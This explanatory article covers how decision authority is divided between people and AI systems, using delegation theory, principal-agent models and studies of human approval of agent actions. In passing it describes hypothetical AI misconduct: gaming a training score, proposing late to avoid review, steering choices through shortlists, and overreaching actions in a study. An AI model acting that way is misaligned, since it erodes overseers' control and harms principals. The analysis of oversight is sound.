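# When an AI should advise and when it should decide: allocating decision authority by domain and reversibility

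## Ways of dividing a decision between a person and an AI

*Decision authority* is the power to settle which action goes ahead. It can be held by a person, an AI system, or some combination of the two, and it is used on behalf of a person or organisation called the *principal*. A hospital that buys dosing software can let the program suggest a dose to a doctor or let it set the pump. A company can ask an AI which bills to pay or give it access to the bank account. The same program can fill either role, so its capability alone does not determine which role it should have.

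Part of the vocabulary for dividing decisions comes from engineers, who faced this problem in cockpits and control rooms long before current AI systems existed. The rest comes from economics, where the standard case is an owner who hires a manager.

### The four steps of a decision

A decision has several parts. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), specialists in human factors (the study of how people work with machines), proposed that automation can apply to four kinds of task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out.

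A company that buys from a few hundred suppliers might use an AI to handle the payments. When a €2,000 invoice arrives from a packaging firm, someone has to collect the invoice, the original order, the delivery note and the bank details on file. Someone has to compare them and work out whether the goods came and whether the company has already paid. Someone then has to choose whether to pay now, wait for the due date, query the bill or refuse it. After that, someone instructs the bank.

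Each step can be assigned to the AI or to a person independently of the others. Offices have long automated only the carrying out of decisions. Under a standing order, for example, the bank's computer pays a company's rent every month but plays no part in judging whether the company owes it. Conversely, an AI might gather the papers, analyse them and choose, while a clerk with no say in the decision types the transfer into the bank's website because the bank gives software no access.

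Engineers had earlier ranked automation on a single scale of ten levels, from a machine that gives no help to one that acts and ignores the human. A single number describes the payments office poorly, because a system that reads every document but chooses nothing could get the same score as one that reads nothing and pays on schedule. Splitting the decision into steps distinguishes the two systems.

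In practice, though, the steps overlap. If an AI that is only supposed to gather invoices hides those that look like duplicates, the clerk never sees them and nobody pays them, so the AI is already doing some of the choosing. Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes human work rather than just replacing it, and can require the operator to do new coordination. A clerk who used to match invoices to orders now has to keep track of what the AI has matched, which is not always less work.

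### Five arrangements

In allocating decision authority, the main question is whether a person is involved between choosing an action and carrying it out. Five arrangements cover most cases, and the €2,000 invoice could be handled under any of them.

Under *advice*, the AI makes a recommendation that has no effect until a person acts on it. The AI tells the clerk that the order and the delivery note match, and suggests paying on the 30th. If the clerk is on holiday, the payment doesn't go out. The clerk can also do something the AI never proposed, such as asking the supplier for a discount.

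Under *approval first*, the AI prepares the payment, and a person must accept it before the bank receives any instruction. As with advice, no money moves if that person is on holiday, but the person now only presses a button instead of making the payment. A clerk who does this four hundred times a day may keep *formal authority*, the recognised right to decide and to overrule, while *real authority*, effective control over the outcome, gradually passes to the AI.

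With *act then check*, the AI pays at once, and a person or another system may reverse the payment afterwards. The clerk's holiday now has the opposite effect, because the payment stands unless someone reverses it. The company depends on somebody noticing a mistake while the bank can still get the money back.

A *discretion limit* is a bound within which the AI may choose freely. For example, the company might let the AI pay any invoice up to €5,000 from a supplier already on its books, without anyone reviewing each payment. An invoice for more than €5,000, or one with new bank details, goes to the clerk. This is *escalation*, the handover of a case from the AI to a person because it falls outside conditions that people set beforehand. People still decide, but they do so in advance and for whole classes of payments.

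*Decision alone* removes the bound. The AI pays, queries or refuses every invoice, whatever its size, and no person is assigned to approve or reverse its decisions. The company chose the software and can switch it off after a bad quarter, but it no longer decides individual payments.

People move between these arrangements as they get used to a system. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports this shift among users of Claude Code, the company's AI programming tool, which by default requires the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval roughly 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions that share had passed 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the AI) to around 9%. Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users stop approving every step and instead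 intervene when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also be giving the tool harder jobs, and the same data show people interrupting more often on complex tasks. Interrupting the tool also may not undo the actions it has already taken.

An organisation can also apply several arrangements to the same work. On Anthropic's main internal platform, approval comes first, but a machine gives it: automated screening examines every action by an AI before it takes effect. In August 2026 that screening blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026). A second layer follows the act-then-check arrangement. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts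 a week and that people read about 50 of them. Since either a person or a machine can do the reviewing, saying that work is checked does not mean that a person checks it.

### Principal, agent and expected loss

In economics, an *agent* is anyone who acts for a principal, as the clerk does for the company. Computer scientists use the word differently. Anthropic defines an AI agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. The AI that pays suppliers is an agent in both senses.

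*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes the principal-agent problem, which arises when a principal delegates a task to an agent whose motivations differ from the principal's. The agent may put its own ends first or withhold information. A human clerk, for example, might favour a supplier who is a cousin. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an AI can act against the principal's interests without any hidden agenda, because its designers may have given it an incomplete objective or because it finds a loophole in the score used to train it. If the company trained its payments AI to maximise the share of invoices paid on time, the AI could score perfectly by paying every invoice, including fraudulent ones.

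An "error" must mean an action that is wrong by the principal's standard, regardless of the AI's own score. That standard is mostly a matter of fact for invoices, but a matter of taste for other tasks, such as designing a compelling logo (an example from Tomašev and colleagues). When it is a matter of taste, nobody can count the errors without asking the principal.

Comparing arrangements takes a common measure, and the usual one is *expected loss*: the size of a loss multiplied by the probability that it happens. Over many similar decisions this comes out as the average loss per decision. Suppose the AI chooses wrongly on one invoice in a hundred (its error rate, *q*), and a wrong payment that nobody ever reverses costs the company €2,000 (the standing loss, *L*). Then:

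*q* × *L* = 0.01 × €2,000 = €20 per invoice.

If the expected loss from an unchecked invoice is €20, a check that takes more than €20 worth of the clerk's time cannot pay for itself, even if the clerk catches every mistake. For a €200,000 invoice, the expected loss is a hundred times larger and far exceeds the cost of half an hour of the clerk's time, so a company would set a discretion limit by amount. Expected loss is an average, which makes it a good guide for a firm that pays thousands of small bills but a bad one for a firm that a single wrong payment would bankrupt, because that firm could not make up the loss on its other payments.

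The same calculation, with the clerk's error rate in place of the AI's, gives the expected loss from leaving the choice to a person. For most decisions, nobody used to work this out because the person was clearly the better judge.

### Why the question has become practical

When AI systems could only produce text, their main role was to advise. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how this changed within the company. Early chatbots generated short snippets of code that employees copied into their editors, but by mid-2026 AI agents ran code themselves and delegated hours of work to other agents. Most of what agents do for outside customers is less dramatic. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Claude, from late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic found that almost half were software engineering, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared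 irreversible. Claude models classified each action separately, so the figures would miss any human check that came later.

Among publicly visible cases, delegation has gone furthest in AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The term comes from a six-level scale by the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the "AI leads" level, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request, while people supervise, correct its course and approve the output. More than 90% of the work had reached at least the level below, "AI collaborates", where the AI does large pieces under close direction and people still make the decisions. None of the work that Anthropic measured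 was fully autonomous.

For the estimate, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records of July 2026 and had Claude models rate how automated each one was. Claude models were therefore rating how much work Claude does, which could bias the results. If Anthropic rated February's tasks the same way, a consistent bias would have affected both months, so the steep rise is more reliable than the exact level.

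The 26% estimate supports the conclusion that AI now makes a great many small choices about method within tasks that people set. In terms of the five arrangements, that is a mixture of approval first, act then check and discretion limits, with very little decision alone. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, take the increase to mean that companies are increasingly handing high-level decisions, such as safety assessments and deployment, to AI agents. The definition of "AI leads" doesn't support that broader conclusion, because a person who approves the output still has formal authority over it. Pistillo and colleagues also find that people still make the consequential go/no-go decisions.

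Keeping a person in each of those small choices now takes a lot of staff time. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Waiting for people also delays the agents' work. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic figure that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle until a person responds. Such a company has to choose which decisions people review, because they can't review them all.

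The other change is in who is right more often. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour, showed its models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, compared the answers with what the researcher had done. It preferred the model's suggestion in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025, and in 64% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic acknowledges that this comparison favored the models, because it chose moments where the human's step had room for improvement. A test with a fixed score is more convincing. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing the same correctness checks. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code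 four times as fast, while Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast on average.

In mid-2026, Anthropic still saw large gaps between its models and people in choosing which goals to pursue. So "people decide better" was a sound reason for people to make some of the company's decisions, but it was false for others. The same reasoning applies to the supplier payments. If the AI makes half as many mistakes as the clerk on routine invoices, a company needs a reason other than accuracy to keep the clerk in charge of them. It may well have one, because the AI's training may have rewarded something other than the company's interest, or its rare mistakes may be the kind that no bank can reverse.

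## Delegating to a better-informed agent whose aims differ

When an AI knows more than the clerk but its aims differ from the company's, the company must either let the clerk decide with less information or accept choices that favor the AI's aims. Economists call the study of this trade-off *delegation theory*. It dates to the late 1970s and Bengt Holmström, whose work, including *On The Theory of Delegation*, concerns a principal who cannot pay the agent for choosing well and can only decide which choices to permit. This assumption fits a deployed AI, since nobody can motivate it with a bonus.

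### One decision under four arrangements

Suppose the company's AI judges how much packaging to order each month. Let θ be the best order for the company, as a share of warehouse capacity, where 0 means buying nothing and 1 means filling the warehouse. The AI knows θ from analysing the sales data, while the company knows only that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The company's loss is the squared distance between the order and θ, so missing by 0.2 gives a loss of 0.04 and missing by 0.4 gives a loss of 0.16. Training penalized the AI more for empty shelves than for overstocking, so it prefers an order of θ + δ. The *difference in aims*, δ, is the distance between the agent's preferred order and the principal's, and in this example it is 0.2. The AI's preferred order can exceed 1 because the company can rent extra space.

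If the company ignores the AI, its best choice is to order 0.5 every month. Its expected loss is then the average squared distance between 0.5 and θ, which is 1/12, or about 0.083.

It could ask the AI for advice instead. But if it simply ordered whatever the AI recommended, the AI would recommend θ + 0.2. A company that saw through this would subtract 0.2, the AI would then have a reason to add 0.4, and so on, with no exact figure that both sides could settle on. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what such an adviser can credibly communicate when talk is free. The answer is only a range in which θ lies, and the ranges get coarser as the aims move apart. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the original proof and supplied a correct one.)

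With δ = 0.2 there are two credible messages, "θ is below 0.1" and "θ is above 0.1". On hearing the first, the company orders the middle of that range, 0.05, and on hearing the second it orders 0.55. When θ is exactly 0.1 the AI wants 0.3, which is halfway between those orders, so it doesn't care which message it sends. Below 0.1 it prefers the small order and above 0.1 the large one, so it has no reason to lie. A third message can't work, because each range has to be longer than the one before by 4δ, or 0.8, and three such ranges don't fit between 0 and 1. A range of length ℓ adds ℓ³/12 to the expected loss, which gives

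(0.1³ + 0.9³) / 12 = 0.061.

This is the most that strategic advice can achieve here. A worse outcome is always possible, in which the AI's messages carry no information and the company ignores them.

Under full delegation, the AI orders θ + 0.2 every month. Its error is always δ = 0.2, so the loss is δ² = 0.040.

Finally, the company can set a discretion limit by letting the AI order any amount up to 1 − δ, which is 0.8. The AI then orders the amount it prefers when θ is below 0.6, and 0.8 when θ is higher. The cases below 0.6 add 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.024 to the loss. In the other cases, the order is at most 0.2 above or below what the company wants, which adds about 0.005. In general the loss is δ² − 4δ³/3, which here is 0.029.

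The same formulas give the expected loss for other differences in aims:

| δ | Company decides uninformed | Strategic advice | Full delegation | Delegation capped at 1 − δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0833 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.1 | 0.0833 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 0.0833 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.3 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |
| 0.4 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.1600 | 0.0747 |
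| 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 |

### Why the cap wins, and when delegation stops paying

The cap beats free choice because some of the orders the AI would place are too large whatever the sales data show. When θ is 0.9, for instance, it would order 1.1. The cap reduces every order above 0.8 to 0.8, which is the average of the best orders over the range where the cap binds (θ from 0.6 to 1). So where the company gives up the AI's information, it gets the order it would have picked knowing only that θ was in that range. A cap of 0.7 would be too tight, because it would bind from 0.5 upwards, where the average best order is 0.75.

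The cap beats advice overall, even though an adviser has no power to act. The company uses advice to pursue its own aims, and an adviser who expects this withholds most of the detail. When θ is 0.15, the two-message arrangement leads to an order of 0.55, nearly four times the right size. Under the cap, the AI orders 0.35. Advice does better in some months (at θ = 0.5 it leads to an order of 0.55, and the cap to 0.7), but its largest error is 0.45, compared with 0.2 under the cap.

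Even full delegation beats advice here. With two messages, the loss from advice is δ² + 1/48, which is always 1/48 more than the loss from letting the AI choose. Wouter Dessein showed in 2002 that delegation also beats advice beyond this example. Alonso and Matouschek (2004) summarise his result in *Relational Delegation*, writing that for a large number of distributions of θ, a principal does better by committing to complete delegation than by keeping the decision and asking for advice.

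The company's commitment not to overrule the AI matters because, when the AI orders 0.5, the company can work out that θ is 0.3 and would gain by cutting the order to 0.3. If it does that, the AI will learn to expect cuts and order more, and the arrangement turns back into advice. Alonso and Matouschek study a principal who always keeps the right to overrule but deals with a succession of agents, and so can build a record of leaving their choices alone. With the best cap, overruling never gains more than δ² on any one decision, so a principal who cares enough about later decisions will hold back. A separate model, by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, covers the gap between formal and real authority. A company can bind itself more simply with software, by giving the AI access to the ordering system and not assigning anyone to edit the orders.

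As aims diverge, advice is the first arrangement to lose its value, carrying no information once δ reaches 0.25. Full delegation becomes worse than an uninformed guess when δ² exceeds 1/12, which happens when δ is about 0.29. Delegation with a cap keeps some value until δ reaches 0.5. At that point the best cap is 0.5 and the AI always orders the capped amount, so the company loses nothing by placing the order itself. Because the best cap falls gradually as δ rises, a company that finds its AI somewhat more biased than it thought should usually lower the cap before it takes the decision back.

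All of this assumes that every θ is equally likely. Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano solved that case in 1991, and later work examined whether a cap remains optimal under other distributions. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, give general conditions under which the best set of permitted choices is a single unbroken range, and show that these conditions hold when aims are close enough. Their earlier paper includes a case where delegation fails at a smaller δ, because small values of θ are much more common than large ones and an agent that wants too much does most of its damage when little is needed. In that case (an exponential distribution, cut off at 1), the principal should delegate up to a threshold only while δ is smaller than the distribution's scale, and otherwise should decide alone.

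The best limit can also leave a gap between permitted orders. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives an example in which, in the notation used here, θ is either 0.4 or 0.9 with equal probability and δ = 0.1. If the company permits only those two orders, an AI that wants 0.5 chooses 0.4 and one that wants 1.0 chooses 0.9, so the company gets exactly what it wants both times. No cap can do this, because a cap that allows 0.9 also allows 0.5. A short menu can therefore work better than a cap when good choices come in a few standard sizes.

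### How well the assumptions fit an AI

The model assumes that the company knows δ and that δ never changes. This simplification is tolerable for a human manager with a known taste for large budgets. But an AI's difference in aims comes from training, and nobody can observe it directly.

The company loses fairly little by basing the cap on a wrong estimate of δ. Suppose it sets the cap at 0.8 because it believes δ is 0.2. If δ is really 0.3, the loss is 0.057, against 0.054 with the ideal cap and 0.090 with no cap. If δ is really 0.1, the loss is 0.010, the same as with no cap. Misjudging the direction of the AI's bias is more serious. If the AI orders 0.2 too little, the cap never restricts it, and the company loses the full 0.04. To reduce that loss, the company would have to anticipate the problem and set a minimum order as well.

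The company may also have no idea how often each θ comes up, as when it enters a new market. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, look for the rule with the smallest worst-case loss. They find that, among fixed rules, full delegation is as good as any for δ up to 0.5, and that above 0.5 the principal should delegate nothing. The cap at 1 − δ gives the same guarantee as full delegation, because no θ makes it miss by more than δ. Randomising the limits does better, but at δ = 0.2 their formula lowers the worst-case loss only from 0.0400 to 0.0393. They also show that if the principal knows only an upper bound on δ, designing for that bound gives the best guarantee.

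The assumption that nobody can check the advice matters more. Economists also study situations in which an informed party can withhold evidence but cannot lie, and *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this work with the tradition of Crawford and Sobel. Suppose the AI can show the company its sales forecast or withhold it, but cannot forge it. If the company treats silence as a sign that θ is 0 and orders nothing, the AI will show the forecast whenever θ is above 0, because an order of θ is closer to what the AI wants than no order. The company therefore learns θ in every case and loses nothing. So when an AI's recommendation comes with evidence that a person can easily check, such as a proof that a computer verifies, advice can be the best of the four arrangements. The theory's case for delegation is strongest for judgements that nobody can check in time.

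*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems shade their advice as the theory predicts. Eight language models played the adviser in this same game. Each prompt gave the model θ, its bias (one of five values from 0 to 0.12) and the payoff rule, and asked for a message. The models hardly ever used coarse ranges and instead stated almost exactly θ plus their bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. The results were almost the same whether the prompt told the model to maximise its own payoff or told it that honesty mattered.

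If the packaging AI behaved like this and the company knew δ, the company could subtract 0.2 from each recommendation, order exactly θ and lose nothing, which no form of delegation can match. If it didn't know δ and followed the advice as given, it would lose 0.04, the same as under full delegation. It would also lose 0.04 if it overcorrected by subtracting 0.4. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which people make both kinds of mistake, giving biased messages too much weight or discounting them too heavily. The human advisers in these experiments also reveal more than the theory predicts.

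The finding is encouraging, but it would be a mistake for a company to base its procedures on it. The researchers' simulated listener had learned from the data how each model's messages related to θ, so the models had nothing to gain from being vague. Some of the models were also capable of vagueness. When the prompt gave the number of credible ranges, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct range in 84% to 99% of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%, although the standard solution is probably in their training data. The bias also came from a prompt, and bias that comes from training may have a different effect. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite simulations in which agents trained by trial and error inside the game tended to pass on less information as their bias grew.

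### When the principal does not know the agent's aims

A cap on order size works because the company knows roughly how the AI will try to inflate orders. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) drops that assumption. In its model, the AI only gives advice, and it wants either exactly what the principal wants or the exact opposite. The principal cannot tell which.

In their example, a risky treatment helps 40% of patients. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and leaving a patient alone is worth 0. Without further information, the best policy is to treat nobody. Suppose the AI sees an attribute that splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and the smaller group contains all the patients who need treatment and no others. A friendly AI reports this, and the average payoff is 0.4. A hostile one reports that nobody in the smaller group needs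 treatment and that two thirds of the larger group do. Since two thirds of 60% is 40%, the report is consistent with everything the principal knows. The principal treats the larger group, and the average payoff is −0.6. Following the AI is therefore worthwhile only if the probability that it is friendly exceeds 60%.

Fudenberg and Liang propose limiting how many cases the AI can influence. If 25% of patients need treatment and the AI sees only an attribute that separates 1% of them from the rest, it can cause the mistreatment of at most that 1%, because no report consistent with the 25% figure could justify treating the other 99%. Restricting the AI's information in this way limits its discretion, whatever its aims, but also limits its benefit in the same proportion. An AI whose aims are exactly opposed to its principal's is an extreme assumption, and most faults in training produce something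 much milder.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) allows for any combination of aims and beliefs. It distinguishes *universal delegation*, where the principal would hand over any decision, from *context-specific delegation*, where she hands over decisions of a particular kind, or accepts the agent because it will do well on average across the problems she expects to face.

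Universal delegation, in which the principal leaves every possible problem to the agent, requires her to trust its beliefs completely, even if it shares her aims. Whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, she must come to expect the same. If their aims may differ, she must also come to agree with the agent's preferences once she knows what it believes and wants. If, even with that knowledge, she would prefer option A in some situation where the agent prefers B, she would lose by delegating a choice between just those two that matters only in that situation. A single disagreement of this kind therefore rules out universal delegation. The proof assumes that the set of possible problems includes such a choice, which is usually not true of a narrow task.

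Their rain example shows that delegating a narrow task can work even when the principal and agent disagree widely. The principal thinks rain is 50% likely and will be offered a bet that pays 1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't know yet. The agent's estimate will be either 60% or 40%, and she knows it is far too cautious, because it always rains when the estimate is 60% and never when it is 40%. At a price of 0.9, the agent turns down the bet even when its estimate is 60%, though she would take it if she knew that estimate. Yet delegating does at least as well as her own guess at every price, and much better at some.

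Delegation helps in a particular context if the agent's knowledge adds more than its differing aims take away. In another of the paper's examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, or leave it shut and get nothing. The average is 2, so on her own she always opens it. Bob knows more because he first sees one of the two values that are *not* in the box. But he values an opened box at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, with equal probability. That makes twelve equally likely cases, and Alice's payoffs in them are as follows.

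| In the box | Bob values it at 4 more | Bob values it at 3 less |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | Opens in both cases: −5, −5 | Leaves it shut in both: 0, 0 |
| 3 | Opens in both cases: 3, 3 | Opens only if he saw −5: 3, 0 |
| 8 | Opens in both cases: 8, 8 | Opens only if he saw −5: 8, 0 |

The payoffs add up to 23, so Alice can expect 23/12 if she delegates and 24/12 if she doesn't. She should therefore keep the decision, by a margin of 1/12. The paper reaches the same conclusion by a much wider margin because its text gives the total of Bob's gains as 32, when the gains in its table add up to 43.

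If Bob shared Alice's aims, he would leave the box shut whenever he saw the 8, and she would earn 28/12. His knowledge therefore adds 4/12 to her earnings, and his different aims subtract 5/12. Compared with Alice's own policy, all of the harm comes from the reluctant Bob, since the eager Bob opens every box just as she does.

With higher stakes the balance can tip the other way. Herrmann and colleagues also consider a box that holds −$400, $25, $100 or $225, which Alice alone would never open. A Bob who shared her aims and had seen one of the other values would earn her about $29 per box. The Bob in the example is more averse to risk than she is, and he still earns her about $23. His different aims cost $6, and delegation is clearly worthwhile. (The paper then adds a $50 fee and still recommends delegating. By the payoffs in its own table, that fee leaves Alice about $2 per box worse off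 than if she had never opened one.)

So far, Alice and Bob have faced the same boxes. Herrmann and colleagues call the range of options and problems an agent can get to its *reach*, and an AI's reach may differ from a person's. In their example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and aims, but Alice has access to three boxes and Bob has access to those three and two better ones. Averaged over the boxes each can access, Alice earns 0.67 and Bob earns 1.90. Alice should therefore delegate to Bob even though his beliefs are no better than hers, and she would still gain from delegating if their aims differed somewhat.

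Reach can also make things worse. Herrmann and colleagues mention that an AI may have options that people lack, such as sophisticated manipulation, and may bring about new situations, such as high-stakes automated negotiation. A company that has watched its AI order packaging for a year has a fair idea of δ for packaging orders. If it then lets the AI negotiate with suppliers, the AI will face choices that no clerk has faced, and the year's record will be weak evidence of δ for those choices.

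## Who decides when a person signs off on an AI's proposal

A company that doesn't trust an AI to act alone can have an employee approve each of the AI's proposals. The employee then has formal authority over every decision, but often doesn't make every decision in practice. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why, using examples from human organizations: shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

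### Why an uninformed person should say yes

In the model, a principal and an agent can carry out one of several projects, or none. The projects look alike until someone investigates them, and at least one would be very bad for the principal. The project that is best for her may not be the best for the agent. The agent investigates and proposes its favourite. The principal can investigate too, and she can always overrule the agent.

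If the person signing off has learned the facts, she picks her own favourite option whatever the agent proposes. If she hasn't, picking blindly risks disaster and doing nothing earns nothing. As long as her aims and the agent's overlap enough, its proposal benefits her on average, so she does best to accept it. She still has formal authority, but the agent has real authority over that decision.

Let *e* be the probability that the person is informed and *E* the probability that the AI is (the paper uses the letters the other way round). Her expected payoff is

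*e*B + (1 − *e*)*E*αB.

Here B is what her best project is worth to her, and α is the share of B that she gets on average when the AI's preferred project goes ahead. In the simplest version of the model, α is the probability that both want the same project. A high α therefore means that their aims are close, whereas a high δ in the packaging example meant that they were far apart. The first term covers the cases where she knows the facts and gets B. The second covers those where only the AI knows them and she gets αB. When neither knows, no project goes ahead and she gets nothing. Aghion and Tirole also subtract a term for the effort she puts into investigating.

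She should say yes only if α is positive. If she expects the AI's proposals to do more harm than good on average, she should refuse them all. Aghion and Tirole also describe a middle course for cases where some projects would cost her money and the agent can show her evidence that she can check without effort. She can then refuse to sign until the agent has ruled out the harmful projects. For example, a clerk who can't judge whether a packaging order is sensible can still insist on proof that the supplier's bank details match those on file.

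### A reviewer with a thousand cases

Suppose the clerk has 480 minutes a day for reviewing the AI's proposed payments and needs 10 minutes to examine one properly. That is enough for 48 payments. If the AI handles 1,000 a day, *e* is at most 0.048. Suppose also that the AI knows the facts in 95% of cases, so *E* is 0.95. The probability that the AI is informed and the clerk isn't is then

(1 − 0.048) × 0.95 = 0.904.

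The AI has real authority over about 90% of the decisions, and the clerk over about 5%. In the remaining 5%, neither knows the facts.

The formula also gives the value of the clerk's work. With α = 0.9, the company would get 0.855B per case without any review, and it gets 0.862B with the clerk. If B averages €20, a full day of careful review adds about €139, which may not cover the clerk's wages. With α = 0.5, the same day's work adds about €504, because the clerk finds more to correct.

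Examining every case would take 21 clerks. A single clerk could open all 1,000 cases but would have only 29 seconds for each. The company's records would then show a human approval for every payment, though the clerk could learn little in that time beyond the AI's summary.

Counting cases can understate the clerk's control, however. If the 48 largest payments account for half the money, a clerk who examines them controls half the money. Examining only the important cases works when they are easy to recognise, as large payments are, but it would miss a fraudulent €900 invoice that looks like all the others.

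### Urgency and other causes

Lack of time can have the same effect even when there is only one proposal. In Aghion and Tirole's version of this problem, a project earns money at a steady rate from its start until it becomes obsolete. The person can investigate only after the proposal arrives, and each minute of checking costs a minute of earnings.

Say an AI proposes a new price for a product in a web shop, and the right price will stay right for another T minutes. The manager has a constant chance λ per minute of working out the best price herself. One more minute of checking costs her α, in units of what the best price earns per minute. With probability λ it also gains her 1 − α for each minute that remains. Ignoring interest, she should approve the proposal without looking at it whenever

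λT ≤ α / (1 − α).

If she needs 10 minutes on average, λ is 0.1. With α = 0.9 the right-hand side is 9, so she should approve any proposal with a useful life of up to 90 minutes without reading it. If the price will stay right for two hours, she should check for at most 30 minutes and then approve. With α = 0.5, she should approve without reading only when the proposal lasts 10 minutes or less. Urgency therefore gives the AI real authority even when the manager has nothing else to do.

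An agent whose aims differ from the principal's may benefit from proposing late, when the principal has little time left to check. Aghion and Tirole point out that a late proposal could therefore be a sign of different aims and deserve extra attention. The principal can also start learning before the proposal arrives. Aghion and Tirole note that company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp it.

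They also point out that when several partners share the profit from a decision, each has less reason to investigate and may leave it to the others, so requiring more signatures on an approval form can reduce how much anyone checks. Partners with conflicting interests may check more. Agents whose results are easy to measure also tend to gain real authority, because the principal can reward good results and so has less reason to supervise them closely. In the 1980s, for example, General Electric's headquarters ran its established businesses largely through budgets and bonuses but involved itself closely in high-tech ones, where results were harder to measure.

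A principal may also deliberately let an agent's decision stand, to build a reputation for overruling only on important matters. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping, because the principal knows the facts and could act on them. They also consider letting the agent start a project that the principal can later stop at a cost, so that the agent acts first and the principal checks afterward.

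### Choosing from the AI's list

An informed principal in this model knows the value of every project, but a clerk who examines a proposal for 10 minutes usually learns only about that proposal and may never hear of a better one.

Suppose five suppliers quote for a packaging contract, at €10,000, €10,500, €11,200, €11,900 and €12,400. The AI's training rewarded punctual deliveries, so it shortlists the three fastest suppliers, which are also the three most expensive. The buyer studies all three and chooses the one at €11,200. She has formal authority and full information about the shortlist, but the AI has in effect set a limit on her discretion by excluding every quote below €11,200.

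Park (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, argues in *Behavioural feasible set* that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even when managers keep formal sign-off. Park adds that some of this authority may belong to the company that sells the AI, because the vendor's training limits what the system will recommend. The customer can change the prompts and the workflow but can't undo the training.

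Park compared versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after alignment training, in which a developer steers a model towards values such as honesty and avoiding harm. Across 20 business scenarios with two options each, the trained version was substantially less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified a change. OpenAI's and Anthropic's commercial models were about as rigid, or more so. Some rigidity is desirable, since an AI shouldn't drop its objection to an unsafe shortcut as soon as a manager mentions a deadline. But a manager who asks the AI three times and gets the same answer may treat the repetition as further evidence, when it results from the vendor's training.

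### What people approve when an AI asks

Real authority is hard to observe. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often a principal overrules her agent, but they warn that an agent may not bother to propose what she would reject. A low count can therefore mean that she has a lot of control or almost none. Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing the AI's proposals themselves.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI reviewer allowed eight actions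 automatically and referred the other ten to the person, including all seven overreaching ones. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information.

The people who decided on every action approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions. Overload explains little of this, because they had only 18 decisions to make and saw a plain description of each action, including any amount or recipient. They took about eight seconds per decision.

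The figure is high partly because 30 of the 34 people in this group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which looks harmless. Without that call, they approved 32% of the overreach. Yan also counts any action outside the assigned task as overreach, even one the person may have wanted, such as buying $12 of travel insurance. No real money or data was at stake. The study therefore measures how well people keep an AI to its task, and only roughly how often they approve something they would regret.

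The group that used standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). This is surprising, because standing rules let people decide calmly beforehand. Yan assigned some of the standing-rules group after the original random assignment had ended, but the gap was 25 points among the original participants.

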